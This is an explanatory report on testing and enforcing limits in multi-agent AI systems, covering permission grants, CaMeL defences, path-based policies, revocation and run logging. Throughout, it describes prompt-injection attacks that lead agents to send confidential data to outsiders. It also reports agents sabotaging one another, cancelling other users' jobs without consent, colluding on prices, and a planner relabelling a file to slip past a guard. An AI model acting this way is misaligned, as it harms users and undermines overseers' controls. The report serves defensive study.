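Tests of single agents can miss effects that appear only in groups, and developers publish few tests of groups. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson counts only two sources of multi-agent evaluations in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. These are some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5 and a simulated business competition called Vending Bench Arena.

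The broadest set of experiments is in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*. Several concern agents that run the same model and so tend to act alike. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 gave their code branch the same name. That was harmless, but the same tendency overwhelmed a shared job queue with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and they set up programs that resubmitted requests up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the queue accepted 117. Frequent retries help an agent that has the queue to itself, so a single-agent test would have missed the problem.

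Groups can also fail to use information that their members have. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to choose between two options, such as two investments. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, while individual agents held the facts that favoured the right one. Over 400 episodes per model, groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17 to 36% for groups running the other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. The reporting system could fail in the same way if the database reader knew that one region's figures were incomplete and didn't press the point.

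In another experiment, three copies of a model were each told to translate the same program into a different programming language, without knowing about the others. They began to sabotage each other's work. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled. In some of the Mythos 5 truces, one agent first won by force and then undid its actions. A test that recorded only the final state would count those runs as successes.

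In the game project, prescribing how agents should organise made little difference. Anthropic compared a prompt that let agents form their own teams with one that prescribed roles and one that appointed a chief executive, and the games were poor in every version. The model mattered more than the prompt. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of code changes that agents merged into the project fell steeply as teams grew from 10 to 80 agents, while newer models merged most of theirs.

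### One agent for each user

Agents may also serve people who want different things. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served every user with teams in which each agent served one user. It used 77 scenarios in four environments and tested up to five models in each. The table gives scores as a percentage of the best possible result, first for Claude Opus 5 and then for Claude Sonnet 5. The agents in these teams could message each other.

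| Environment | Team | One agent for all | What helped the team most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share a token budget too small for all their jobs | 30 / 12 | 64 / 32 | A lead agent told to rank jobs by value |
| Programmers share a queue for merging code before a deadline | 81 / 78 | 92 / 93 | Telling agents the priority order and dropping the last item |
| Urgent patients need places in a full clinic calendar | 70.5 / 65.3 | 84.3 / 74.2 | Firmer booking instructions |
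| A group shares a food order or a travel booking | About half the single agent's rate | Honoured one user's special request about twice as often | Blocking checkout until the agent has read its messages |

Besides being alone, the single agent has the advantage of receiving every user's request in one place. But missing information explains only part of the gap. In the clinic scenarios where facts arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams failed some urgent patients, and in 80% of those failures one agent had all the relevant facts by the end.

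With the token budget, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Adding a lead told to rank jobs by value supplied the decision the teams had lacked, and the Claude teams with a lead beat the single agent at four and eight users, but not at sixteen. In the food and travel scenarios, allowing only a lead to check out made no real difference. Agents there often completed an order before reading a message that had already arrived. The special request had reached the agent that placed the order in at least 94% of completed team episodes, but it was in that agent's context when it ordered in only 47 to 67%. A test that counts messages sent would therefore overstate what the agents knew.

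The researchers tested the fixes for this environment by rerunning failed episodes. With no change, Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 45.5% of the reruns. The checkout block raised this to 73.1%. The lead agent's figure was 47.4%, which would have looked like a successful repair of almost half the failures without the unchanged reruns for comparison.

A group can also score better while its agents behave badly. In the token-budget scenarios, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, and episodes where this happened usually scored higher. A Claude model judged whether there was consent, and nobody checked its judgements against people's, so the exact rates are uncertain. The study applies most directly to systems where several people's agents compete for something. The four agents in the reporting system all work on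 one request, but similar problems would arise if each department sent its own planner to a shared database.

### Biases that no single agent has

Flint Ashery and colleagues traced how a bias developed in the two-letter version of their naming game, in which agents score by choosing the same letter. When the letters were Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, which is not statistically distinguishable from an even split. It chose M 48.7% of the time on its second turn and 56.3% on its third.

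The skew came from how agents responded to particular histories. An agent that had first played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M next in 84.8% of cases. An unbiased agent would have chosen Q equally often with the letters swapped, but this one did so in only 45.1% of cases. Tests that always start with an empty memory can't detect this, so it's better to also test agents partway through a run, using histories from real runs.

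Barrie and Törnberg questioned whether the game reveals anything about groups. They argued that the models may recognise the game from their training data and reproduce its known outcome, and that agreement is trivial if agents repeat whatever worked last time. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) answers that knowing the game wouldn't tell an agent which letter to choose. It also reports that the models assumed they had a single partner, and that a committed minority could overturn an established choice. The reply is more convincing about the bias than about the agreement, since repeating a successful choice is an obvious strategy. For testing, where the bias comes from matters less than the fact that it didn't appear when agents were tested alone.

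Group size also affects what agents choose. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) measured how four models choose between two words after every possible history, then used those probabilities to simulate much larger groups. Interaction sometimes strengthened or reversed an agent's preference, and sometimes created one where there had been none. With one pair of words, a single Llama agent preferred the first, but groups of six or more tended towards the second. Some groups became fully predictable at two agents, others only at around 10,000. Results from a pilot with four agents may therefore not hold when designers deploy forty.

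So does the starting point. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeatedly told an agent what all the others thought and asked it to choose between two opinions. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the chance of choosing the first opinion closely followed

P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

Here m is the group's balance of opinion, from −1 if everyone supports the second opinion to 1 if everyone supports the first. β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures their own leaning. In an invented example with β = 2 and h = 0.1, an agent in an evenly split group chooses the first opinion 60% of the time. If nine in ten of the others support the second (m = −0.8), it chooses the first only 6% of the time, so the group keeps its majority for the second.

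For the model Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the range where a group can get stuck like this. De Marzo and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean that the group settles against its own leaning, which may or may not be harmful. The agents did nothing except state opinions. The practical lesson applies to designs in which agents see each other's verdicts before giving their own. If the reporting system used several fact-checkers this way, the tester should include runs in which the first few verdicts are wrong.

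### Testing for links that should not exist

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI intended to work in isolation began communicating and assigning one another work, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*. When an inventory lists no link between two agents, the assessor has to test whether that is true of the running system.

Removing the message tool is not enough to isolate agents. When Anthropic had agents compete as sellers, those with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. After the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched prices to the penny by reading the public listings. In the clinic scenarios of Paliskara and colleagues, Opus 5 agents without a message tool could still read and write shared patient notes, and they did better than agents with the tool (81.0% against 69.5%).

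A simple first test is to put a unique, harmless phrase in the web searcher's input and search for it in everything the mailer receives, apart from what the planner passes on. This finds copied text but misses paraphrases and signals such as a matched price. To catch some of those, the assessor can run the supposedly isolated agents together and then separately, many times each. If their choices differ between the two conditions, something is connecting them, although it may only be competition for the same machine.

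### What to measure

To measure how much realized graphs vary, the assessor can compute the Jaccard similarity between two runs, as *MAESTRO* also does. This is the number of links that both runs used divided by the number that at least one used. If one run uses the links from the planner to all three specialists and another uses only two of them, the similarity is 2/3. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) adds measures for the order of actions and for how often each kind occurs.

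The average similarity between runs can hide a rare run that matters. If 299 of 300 runs are identical and the last has a similarity of only 0.5 to the rest, the average over all pairs is still 0.997. The assessor should therefore list every distinct graph and read the rare ones. A standard estimate by Alan Turing and I. J. Good gives the chance that the next run will produce a new graph. If 12 of 300 runs each produced a graph that no other run produced, that chance is about 12/300, or 4%.

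Two runs with the same graph can do very different things. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) separates the sequence of tools an agent calls from the arguments it gives them, and hypothesises that the arguments vary much more. The database reader might run one query in every test, but request regional totals in most tests and customer names in a few. For sensitive tools, the assessor should also measure how much the arguments vary.

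**Delegation depth** is the length of the longest chain of delegations in a run. It is 1 if the planner delegates to a specialist that finishes the job, and 2 if the specialist delegates part of it. The assessor should record the whole distribution, the largest value and how often a run reaches the permitted maximum. If the system's inventory permits a depth of only 1 and a run reaches 2, either the inventory is wrong or a limit has failed.

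**Query rates.** An overall query rate is of little use, because an agent can ask many pointless questions and still omit the important one. The assessor can build pairs of cases that look the same to the agent, where the answer to a query would change the right decision in one case but not the other. It also helps to record separately whether the agent asked, whether the answer was correct, whether it reached the receiving agent's context in time, and whether it changed the decision. Rates for queries that could expose confidential data need to be broken down by who asked whom.

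Tests should compare a group's outcomes with those of a single agent given the same request, facts and total budget. In a search for software flaws, Anthropic's team of 45 agents found 266 and a set of independent agents found 21. But the team used about four times as many tokens, and roughly half of the flaws it found were in files outside the independent agents' assigned areas. Within those areas, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token.

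Both sides of the comparison need repeated runs. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) describes a medical system that ranks possible rare diseases. Its developers removed agents that act after the ranking and can't change it, then reran the system on 624 patients. The share of patients whose correct disease was ranked first still moved by up to 2.4 percentage points, purely because the model's answers varied. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) reports variation between runs even with the model's randomness set to zero, because of how providers batch and distribute requests.

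*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) scores the consistency of an agent's outcomes on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 0 when half the runs succeed and 0.64 when nine out of ten do. An agent that fails every run scores 1, the maximum, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate.

The assessor should also score harm separately from performance. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes simulated consultancies and software teams whose agents found more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent did.

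## Setting limits on runtime decisions

Tests can estimate how often the mailer in the reporting system would write to a stranger, but a limit can stop it from doing so if software outside the model checks each choice against options people set before the run. That check turns an open decision into a bounded one. Limits range from a short list of permitted recipients to a complete plan that the agents can't change once they start reading outside data.

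### Lists of permitted recipients

The harness can hold a list of the addresses the mailer may use and reject any call that names an address not on the list. It can limit delegation in the same way. *AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a system in which a delegation fails unless someone has written a rule naming both the type of agent that hands over the task and the type that receives it.

One carelessly added permission can undo the protection. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) tested software that checks agents' actions against their permissions, using 45 attacks on five office workflows. In one workflow, a contract contains a hidden instruction to send its confidential clauses to an outside address. No attack succeeded when the permissions were as narrow as the work allowed, but 30 succeeded after the researchers added a single outside destination, as someone might for convenience.

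Lists of recipients also don't limit what a message contains. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that if a check doesn't depend on a message's content or volume, any secret can leak through any approved destination that outsiders can read. Such a check gives the same result for a harmless message and a secret one sent the same way, so allowing the first means allowing the second. The reporting system would have this weakness if the managers' mailing list included an outside consultant.

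### Caps on depth and spending

A list doesn't limit how often an agent acts, so designers also need caps. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes starting each session with six caps that the agents can't raise, including caps on delegation depth, irreversible effects and computing cost. A new agent inherits the amount that the agents above it have already used. Without that rule, a planner with a $10 budget could create three sub-agents with $10 each, raising the total to $40.

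Agents that work in parallel can also exceed a shared budget. If $2 remains and two agents both check the balance before either spends, each can spend $2. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) therefore requires the software to check and reserve the money in one indivisible step.

Agents may also treat a cap as a target. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026), four agents requested shares of 100 units of computing capacity, with each request capped at 30. Telling agents the cap led some that needed less than 30 to request exactly 30. The number of these requests rose from 0 to 7 out of 256 when agents pursued their own payoff, and from 2 to 16 when they pursued the group's total. Adding an instruction to request only what the task needed reduced both numbers to zero. The effect is small, but the instruction is easy to add.

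### Permissions that can only shrink

When one agent delegates to another, the harness can issue the receiving agent a grant, which is a record of what it may do. DelegateGuard writes a grant as

G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩

Here h is the agent that holds the grant, p is the purpose, L is the set of data labels the agent may handle, O is the set of permitted operations and S is the set of permitted destinations. The number d is how many more levels of delegation the grant allows, and r shows whether someone has revoked it. An agent can issue a further grant G′ only if

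p′ is within p, L′ ⊆ L, O′ ⊆ O, S′ ⊆ S and d′ < d

An agent can therefore pass on less than it holds but never more.

Standing specialists need an extra step because the database reader can access the sales tables no matter which agent is asking. Under Muruaga's scheme, an agent handling a delegated task gets only the permissions that both it and the delegating agent hold. If the web searcher has no rights to sales data and asks the database reader for some, the harness refuses the query. This works only if the harness treats queries between peers like delegations, since they can also end in a database read. The scheme also requires the planner to hold every permission its specialists will use on its behalf, so misleading the planner can do more damage than misleading any other agent.

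Without such grants, tool calls tend to lose their link to the user's permission. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how an orchestrator summarises the user's task, a sub-agent receives part of the summary, and the final tool call carries a credential that identifies the software but not the user. The tool therefore cannot confirm whether the user authorised the action.

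In Tran-Truong and colleagues' tests, two small open models proposed what the attacker wanted in 42 and 44 of the 45 attacked runs, and DelegateGuard blocked every proposal. That result mostly confirms that the software follows its specification, because each attack required something outside the grant. A longer test, in which agents talked to each other and could retry after a refusal, is more informative. Leaks fell from 38 of 45 attacked runs to 9, and all nine went through public code-review comments, which the workflow had to permit.

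### Approval points

Some actions are too risky for automatic permission but too useful to ban. Muruaga scores each proposed action a by

I(a) = w₁ · irreversibility + w₂ · reach + w₃ · sensitivity

where each factor runs from 0 to 1 and the designers choose the weights. If the score exceeds a threshold, the action needs an approval token, which works once and only for that exact action. A manager's approval of one email therefore can't cover a second email to a different address. The software has to check the token, because a prompt can't enforce it.

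Muruaga tested the whole scheme with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with hidden instructions in the data. The share of tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the software refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person granted approval. A simulated person causes no delay and never approves something without reading it, so these figures don't show how well real reviewers would do.

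### Plans settled before the agents read outside data

In the plan-then-execute pattern, a model writes a complete plan from the user's request before it sees any outside data, and software then carries out the plan. A hostile web page read during execution therefore cannot add a step to the plan.

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) is the best-known design of this type. One model uses the user's request and the tool descriptions to write the plan as a short program. A separate model reads untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and can check a policy before each tool call. For instance, it could refuse to email an address that came from a web page.

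Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, show that giving every agent this protection doesn't protect a team of agents. A planner's program for the weekly report might look like this:

```
sales  = database_reader("Total sales by region for last week")
page   = web_searcher("Find the competitor's published sales")
report = reading_model("Write the weekly report", sales, page)
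mailer("Email this report to the managers: " + report)
```

The mailer is an agent, so it treats the whole last line as its instructions, including whatever the page contributed to the report. If it were a plain tool with a fixed address, a hidden instruction in the page could at worst corrupt the report's text. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested nearly the same setup with three agents on GPT-5.2. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to go to a colleague on Slack, and an instruction planted in the database led the last agent to email the summary to an outsider as well. They also prove that, under a mild assumption about what users can ask for, the guarantee fails in any hierarchy of two or more such agents if one of their tools returns untrusted data.

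Their successor design, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so the last line becomes:

```
mailer("Email the attached report to the managers", data = report)
```

The mailer's planning model receives only the instruction. The table gives the percentage of harmless tasks that teams completed on the researchers' multi-agent version of AgentDojo, and how often attacks succeeded without CaMeL.

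| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1 | 84.4 | 84.4 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 24.7 | 36.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3 | 42.3 | 26.8 | 24.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 27.8 | 13.4 | 7.2 | 2.1 |

The row for Fable 5 excludes the tasks it refused, about half of the total. Attacks succeeded at most 0.5% of the time with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL.

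Peters-Gill and colleagues call the loss modest for the strongest models. That seems generous, since GPT-5.5 lost about 20 points here, and on a second benchmark, about industrial equipment, Fable 5 lost 20 and GPT-5.5 lost 8. GPT-5.5 also resisted every attack without the defence, though nobody had adapted these standard attacks to the model. The case for using multi-CaMeL with a strong model therefore rests on its guarantee against untried attacks. *ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL also runs significantly slower than lightweight defences.

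Most tasks failed because the agents had committed to a plan too early. An ordinary agent can run another search when it finds it needs one, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already contains that branch. In some runs, a sub-agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby ones, and the parent's program continued without adjusting for the change.

Writing more branches in advance helps only up to a point. According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for operating a computer through its screen need roughly ten times as many tool calls and branches as AgentDojo plans, and about half the steps are fallbacks that don't run. An attacker can also use false data to steer the program into a branch they prefer. If the plan calls a fact-checker only when two figures conflict, an attacker who controls one page can avoid the check by repeating the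 other source's figure.

### Rules that depend on the path

Some harms come from a combination of permitted actions. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that software has to judge each action in light of what came before it. They define a policy as a function

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

A is the agent, P is the path of steps it has completed, s\* is its proposed next action, and Σ is a shared record of relevant facts about the whole organisation. The output is the probability that the action would violate the policy. The function is deterministic, so an auditor with the same inputs and a log of the earlier steps can reproduce the decision.

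In the reporting system, the database reader may read confidential sales data and the mailer may send email. Banning all email after such a read would block every weekly report, so the rule must apply only to email to outsiders. Let π equal 1 if s\* is an email to an outside address and Σ shows that an agent has read the sales tables during this run, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the mailer sometimes has to write to a competitor's press office.

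| Proposed action | What Σ shows beforehand | π | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailer asks the press office for its figures | No sales data read | 0 | Allowed |
| Database reader queries the sales tables | No sales data read | 0 | Allowed |
| Mailer sends the report to the managers | Sales data read | 0 | Allowed |
| Mailer writes to the press office again | Sales data read | 1 | Blocked |

The first and last actions can differ only in timing. The mailer's own path doesn't contain the database query, because another agent ran it, so the rule works only if the harness updates Σ after every agent's steps. The rule is also crude, since it can block a harmless email such as a thank-you note.

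Other controls handle this rule less well:

| Control | What it can do here | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Make the mailer less likely to write to outsiders after the query | Stop the email if the mailer tries to send it |
| Ordinary access control | Remove the email tool or the database access altogether | Allow both and forbid only the dangerous order |
| Human approval | Let a person refuse a particular email | Decide when to ask, show the reviewer the earlier steps, or undo a leak that has already happened |

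Kaptein and colleagues treat human approval as a step that a policy can require, but warn that reviewers who face too many requests will approve them without much thought. The contrast they draw with access control is narrower than it first appears, because access control can also depend on earlier actions. For example, a harness could withdraw the email tool as soon as any agent queries the sales tables.

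They combine several policies into one score, 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…, which they describe as the probability of at least one violation. It equals that probability only if the violations are independent. Three policies that each return 0.2 give a combined score of 0.49, so an action can be blocked even though each policy gives it a low score. The scores also need to be calibrated against real violations, and nobody has the data for that yet.

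The paper contains no experiments, and all three authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company whose policy engine the paper presents as its reference implementation. The argument that order matters does not depend on experiments, but the paper gives no evidence about how well such an engine works.

### Testing rules about paths

Muruaga tested a related rule, which forbids certain pairs of action types in the same session. On 544 data-stealing cases from the InjecAgent benchmark, a complete set of forbidden pairs reduced the attack success rate from 100% to zero. With one pair missing, 39.9% of attacks succeeded. In a separate test, an attack evaded the pair rules by copying data into a file before passing it on, but a rule covering a sequence of three steps caught it. An attack spread over two sessions got through because the record of past actions resets each session. If the reporting system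 saved notes between weeks, an agent could read the figures one week and send them the next.

A plan fixed in advance can be checked against such rules before it runs. Kaptein and colleagues say that software can enforce the rules only during a run, which is true when agents choose their steps as they go. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) maps every route a CaMeL program could take and tests rules of the form "after a, b never occurs" on all of them. If a rule fails, the planning model receives an example of the failure and can rewrite the plan.

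CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans that the researchers wrote for a security team, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. This gap was expected, because the researchers chose the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express. CaMeLoT could fully express 22 of 28 CaMeL policies. Others depend on facts available only at runtime, such as who can currently read a shared file. If sub-agents write their own plans, checking only the orchestrator's plan would also miss the steps they add.

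### An experiment on rules and enforcement

Abdullah X's main experiment compares ways of enforcing one rule about delegation. A planning agent at an organisation called Alpha holds a restricted file and needs a specialist. It can choose a suitable specialist at Alpha or one at another organisation, Beta, but the file may go to Beta only after approval or an authorised removal of the sensitive parts. Choosing Beta's specialist is always worth 10 points, while choosing Alpha's is worth 10, 8, 5 or 2. Asking for approval first is worth 9.

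Four models each ran 96 scenarios under each of six sets of rules, which gives 384 runs per set. "Completed" in the table means the planner finished the task without breaking the rule.

| Rules | What enforces them | Violations | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 46 (12.0%) | 86.5% |
| Short prompt | Nothing | 27 (7.0%) | 90.9% |
| Detailed prompt, which says that rewording or relabelling a file doesn't lift its restrictions | Nothing | 0 | 95.1% |
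| Detailed prompt plus the file's original permission | Nothing | 7 (1.8%) | 93.5% |
| Guard that checks the file's current label | Software | 22 (5.7%) | 93.2% |
| Guard that checks the original permission and any authorised change to it | Software | 0 | 95.6% |

With no rules, violations rose from 0% when both routes paid the same to 20.8% when the internal route paid least. There were no violations under either the detailed prompt or the stricter guard. Under the prompt, the planner never attempted one, so a design that relies on the prompt depends on the next model behaving equally well. Under the guard, the planner attempted violations in 51 runs. The guard blocked them all, and the planner went on to complete the task properly in 44 of those runs. A design that relies on the guard depends on the guard having the right record.

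All 22 violations under the weaker guard came from scenarios in which an ordinary change to the file, such as relabelling it, made its current label permissive. The experiment built in this flaw to test whether models would use it. DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for 18 of the violations, and two of the four models had none. The reporting system would have the same flaw if its harness treated a summary of the sales table as public because an agent had saved it under a new name.

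The results don't show that a good prompt is as safe as enforcement. The detailed prompt warned the planner about relabelling, but the weaker guard's instructions didn't, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the warning from the effect of enforcement. Each run also ended as soon as a specialist accepted the task, so the planner was the only live model. Zero violations in 384 runs is compatible with a true rate of about 1%, and the rate could be higher on other tasks.

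### Adjusting how much to delegate

The limits described so far don't change with risk. *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (Sun, 2026) proposes adjusting a sub-agent's freedom during the run, using a number α that sets how much authority it receives. At α = 0 the sub-agent only makes recommendations, and at α = 1 it acts without review.

The system learns at two levels. The inner level chooses a sub-agent and a value of α for each task so as to minimise

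λ(s) · (safety loss) + (1 − λ(s)) · (efficiency loss)

while keeping the probability of a safe decision at or above 1 − δ, where δ is a risk the operator accepts. The outer level learns λ(s), the weight on safety in situation s, which is supposed to rise when the situation is dangerous.

The framework assumes that a list of safe decisions already exists and that the optimisation problem has a convenient mathematical form, which systems built on neural networks often lack. Its main theorem is that a higher weight on safety produces a safer policy, but one of the assumptions, that a higher weight lowers the safety loss, is nearly the same claim.

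Another problem is that the outer level minimises the same weighted sum, so it can lower its score by putting weight on whichever loss is smaller. With a safety loss of 0.4 and an efficiency loss of 0.1, a safety weight of λ = 0.9 gives 0.37 and λ = 0.1 gives 0.13. Training could therefore put less weight on safety in the situations where safety is worst, and Sun doesn't prove that it won't.

Sun reports no experimental results, only plans for tests on medical, financial and educational data. In the planned tests, much of the protection comes from caps that a person wrote, such as a maximum α of 0.70 for severely ill patients. Intermediate values also suit decisions that can be blended, such as how to combine two investment portfolios, better than all-or-nothing decisions, such as whether the mailer sends an email.

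### Costs, detours and missing rules

Limits can make agents less useful, but the measured effect varies so much that each limit has to be judged separately. Fixing the report's recipients in advance makes almost no difference, while GPT-5.5 completed about a fifth fewer tasks on one benchmark when it had to settle the whole plan before starting. Agents can also have plenty of freedom under tight restrictions on what they can reach, as the thousand agents in the November Fermat project did.

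Limits can also push agents onto unforeseen routes. Kaptein and colleagues raise this possibility without evidence, and Abdullah X provides some. In 32 runs, the weaker guard blocked at least one attempt, and in 8 of those runs the planner later broke the rule. Models can also plan around a rule in advance. In one run, DeepSeek recognised that the current policy blocked the more valuable route, so it relabelled the file before sending it, although its instructions did not tell it to look for a loophole. After adding a limit, an assessor should therefore check both whether refusals work and what agents do after them. Agents that can run code need particular attention because they may be able to write a program that bypasses the harness to reach a service.

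The hardest objection to answer is that someone has to think of each rule. In Muruaga's tests with a fully compromised model, 18 of 609 attacks succeeded. Four succeeded because no rule forbade deleting a file after reading one, and the other 14 used the same type of action as the user's legitimate task.

Designers need less foresight if they list what agents may do and block everything else. They will still make mistakes, but more of the mistakes will be safe. When Tran-Truong and colleagues left a necessary operation out of the permissions, DelegateGuard blocked all 45 harmless tasks, which a company would notice on the first day. Allowing the extra outside destination blocked no harmless tasks, so ordinary use would not have revealed that mistake.

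### Stopping a run

Halting an orchestrator doesn't necessarily halt the work it has delegated. Suppose someone cancels the weekly report after the planner has assigned the mailer to send it. The mailer's task may still be waiting in a queue, and when the mailer starts, it has a valid instruction, a working email tool and no sign that the report was cancelled.

DelegateGuard links each grant to the one it came from, so revoking the planner's grant also revokes every grant below it. Tran-Truong and colleagues tested this in five workflows by cancelling the orchestrator's task and then having a worker attempt its usual transmission. A fixed list of destinations allowed all five transmissions because the destinations were still on the list, while DelegateGuard blocked all five. The check has to happen at each action, so *AGENTCAP* verifies every link in the chain each time, without relying on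 earlier results.

Revocation works only on actions that pass through the checking software. If the database reader logs in with its own permanent password, cancelling the planner's grant doesn't affect the reader's access. Revocation doesn't stop a sub-agent's loop either, so the sub-agent can keep spending money on model calls until the harness ends its process. Nor can revocation recall a sent email or finish a half-completed change to a database.

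To stop a run, the harness should therefore first refuse new sub-agents and delegations, so that the set of agents to stop no longer grows. It should then revoke the run's grants, end the loops and list the actions that each agent had completed or left unfinished. Revoking only that run's grants, instead of shutting down the mailer, lets the mailer keep working for other users.

The assessor can test the procedure by cancelling runs at different points, including while a sub-agent is queued and while a tool call is running. If a sub-agent takes any new action after the cancellation, the stop button does not stop all of the delegated work.

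## Recording runs and finding the cause of a failure

People can list what each agent did before a run was stopped, or investigate a failure, only if the harness kept a record. An auditor can check a fixed decision, such as the rule that only the mailer holds the email tool, by reading the configuration, confirming that the harness enforces it and finding out which version was in force during the run. The configuration also lists the agents to which the planner may delegate a task, but it doesn't show which one the planner chose. The realized graph shows that choice, and the trace behind the graph shows what the agents told each other.

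In some systems, agents' permissions can change during a run. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) therefore defines the record of a run to include the current agents, their permissions and the permitted links at every step, along with each action and its result. An auditor who had only the starting configuration couldn't tell whether an agent that used a tool at step 40 had permission to use it at that step.

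### What to record

Zhang's trace schema is a good starting point. It requires run and task identifiers, a list of events, the edges connecting them, the costs, and the rewards, which matter mainly for training. The table matches the schema's event types with the events an auditor of the reporting system needs.

| Event | Closest type in Zhang's schema | Details the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Spawn | Spawn | The new agent's instructions, tools and permissions |
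| Delegation | Orchestrator decision, then message | The task, the context and the step limit |
| Peer query | Message | A label that separates it from a delegation |
| Reply | Return, or message | The query or delegation it answers |
| Tool call | Tool call and tool result | The arguments, the result and any error |
| Combination | Aggregate | Which replies went into the result |
| Stop | None | Who or what ended the run, and why |

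The schema also has types for removing an agent, for human interventions and for safety events, which would cover approvals and blocked actions.

Every event then needs the same few fields:

- the time, the sender and the recipient
- the parent event or events, meaning those that led to this one
- the authority passed on, such as the tools, data or money the recipient may use
- the versions of the template, prompt and model
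- the exact input the agent received

The parent field shows which request a reply answers, which timestamps alone don't show. Zhang's description of the schema mentions no field for authority or versions, so the designers would have to add both. His software for checking records tests whether the required fields exist, every edge points to a real event and the costs are non-negative. A record can pass those tests even if an event was never logged. Zhang also provides a reporting checklist, which covers whether a system separately logs untrusted tool output, messages between agents, shared memory and human interventions. The earlier version of the reporting system would have failed on shared memory because nothing recorded changes to its folder.

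Logs often omit the exact input to each agent. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, point out that a list of outputs shows the order in which agents acted but not the information each one had. They captured the inputs without changing the agents, by placing software between the agents and the model to record every request and response. The harness could also record these. The agents shouldn't keep the log, because an agent's account of its own work may be wrong, like any of its other outputs.

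### A wrong figure reaches a client

Suppose a client asks the company for a competitor's sales in October 2026, and the designers have approved the client's address. The right answer is €3.9 million, but the client receives a report that says €3.1 million. The harness recorded eight events:

| No. | Time | Event | From and to | Parent | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00:02 | Delegation | Planner to web searcher | Client's request | "Find the competitor's October sales" |
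| 2 | 09:00:09 | Tool call | Web searcher opens a press release | 1 | "October 2025: €3.1 million" |
| 3 | 09:00:10 | Tool call | Web searcher opens a trade journal | 1 | "October 2026: €3.9 million" |
| 4 | 09:00:21 | Reply | Web searcher to planner | 2, 3 | "The company reports €3.1 million. A trade journal has €3.9 million." |
| 5 | 09:00:30 | Combination | Planner | 4 | The report gives €3.1 million |
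| 6 | 09:00:33 | Delegation | Planner to mailer | 5 | "Send this report to the client" |
| 7 | 09:00:41 | Tool call | Mailer sends an email | 6 | The report, to the client's address |
| 8 | 09:00:42 | Stop | Harness | 7 | Report sent |

The full record would also hold the authority that events 1 and 6 passed on, and the versions in use.

The sender and recipient fields are enough to rebuild the realized graph:

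```
Web searcher <--> Planner --> Mailer
```

The database reader took no part, and neither did a fact-checker.

The investigator traces the figure by following the parent fields backward. The email in event 7 carried the report from event 5. The report took its number from the reply in event 4, which took it from the press release in event 2. The press release was correct about 2025, but the web searcher left out the year. The planner had two different numbers and chose the company's own figure without finding out why they differed.

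### Design fault or runtime fault

The log shows that the planner didn't call a fact-checker, but not whether it could have. The investigator has to compare the log with the version of the template that was in force, and the same eight events can lead to three diagnoses:

| What the template said | Diagnosis | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about fact-checkers | Design fault: the system had no checking step | Add one |
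| The planner may create a fact-checker | Runtime fault: the planner skipped an available check | Require the check when sources conflict |
| The harness calls a fact-checker when figures conflict | Enforcement fault: the rule didn't work | Find out why, for example because the figures arrived as prose |

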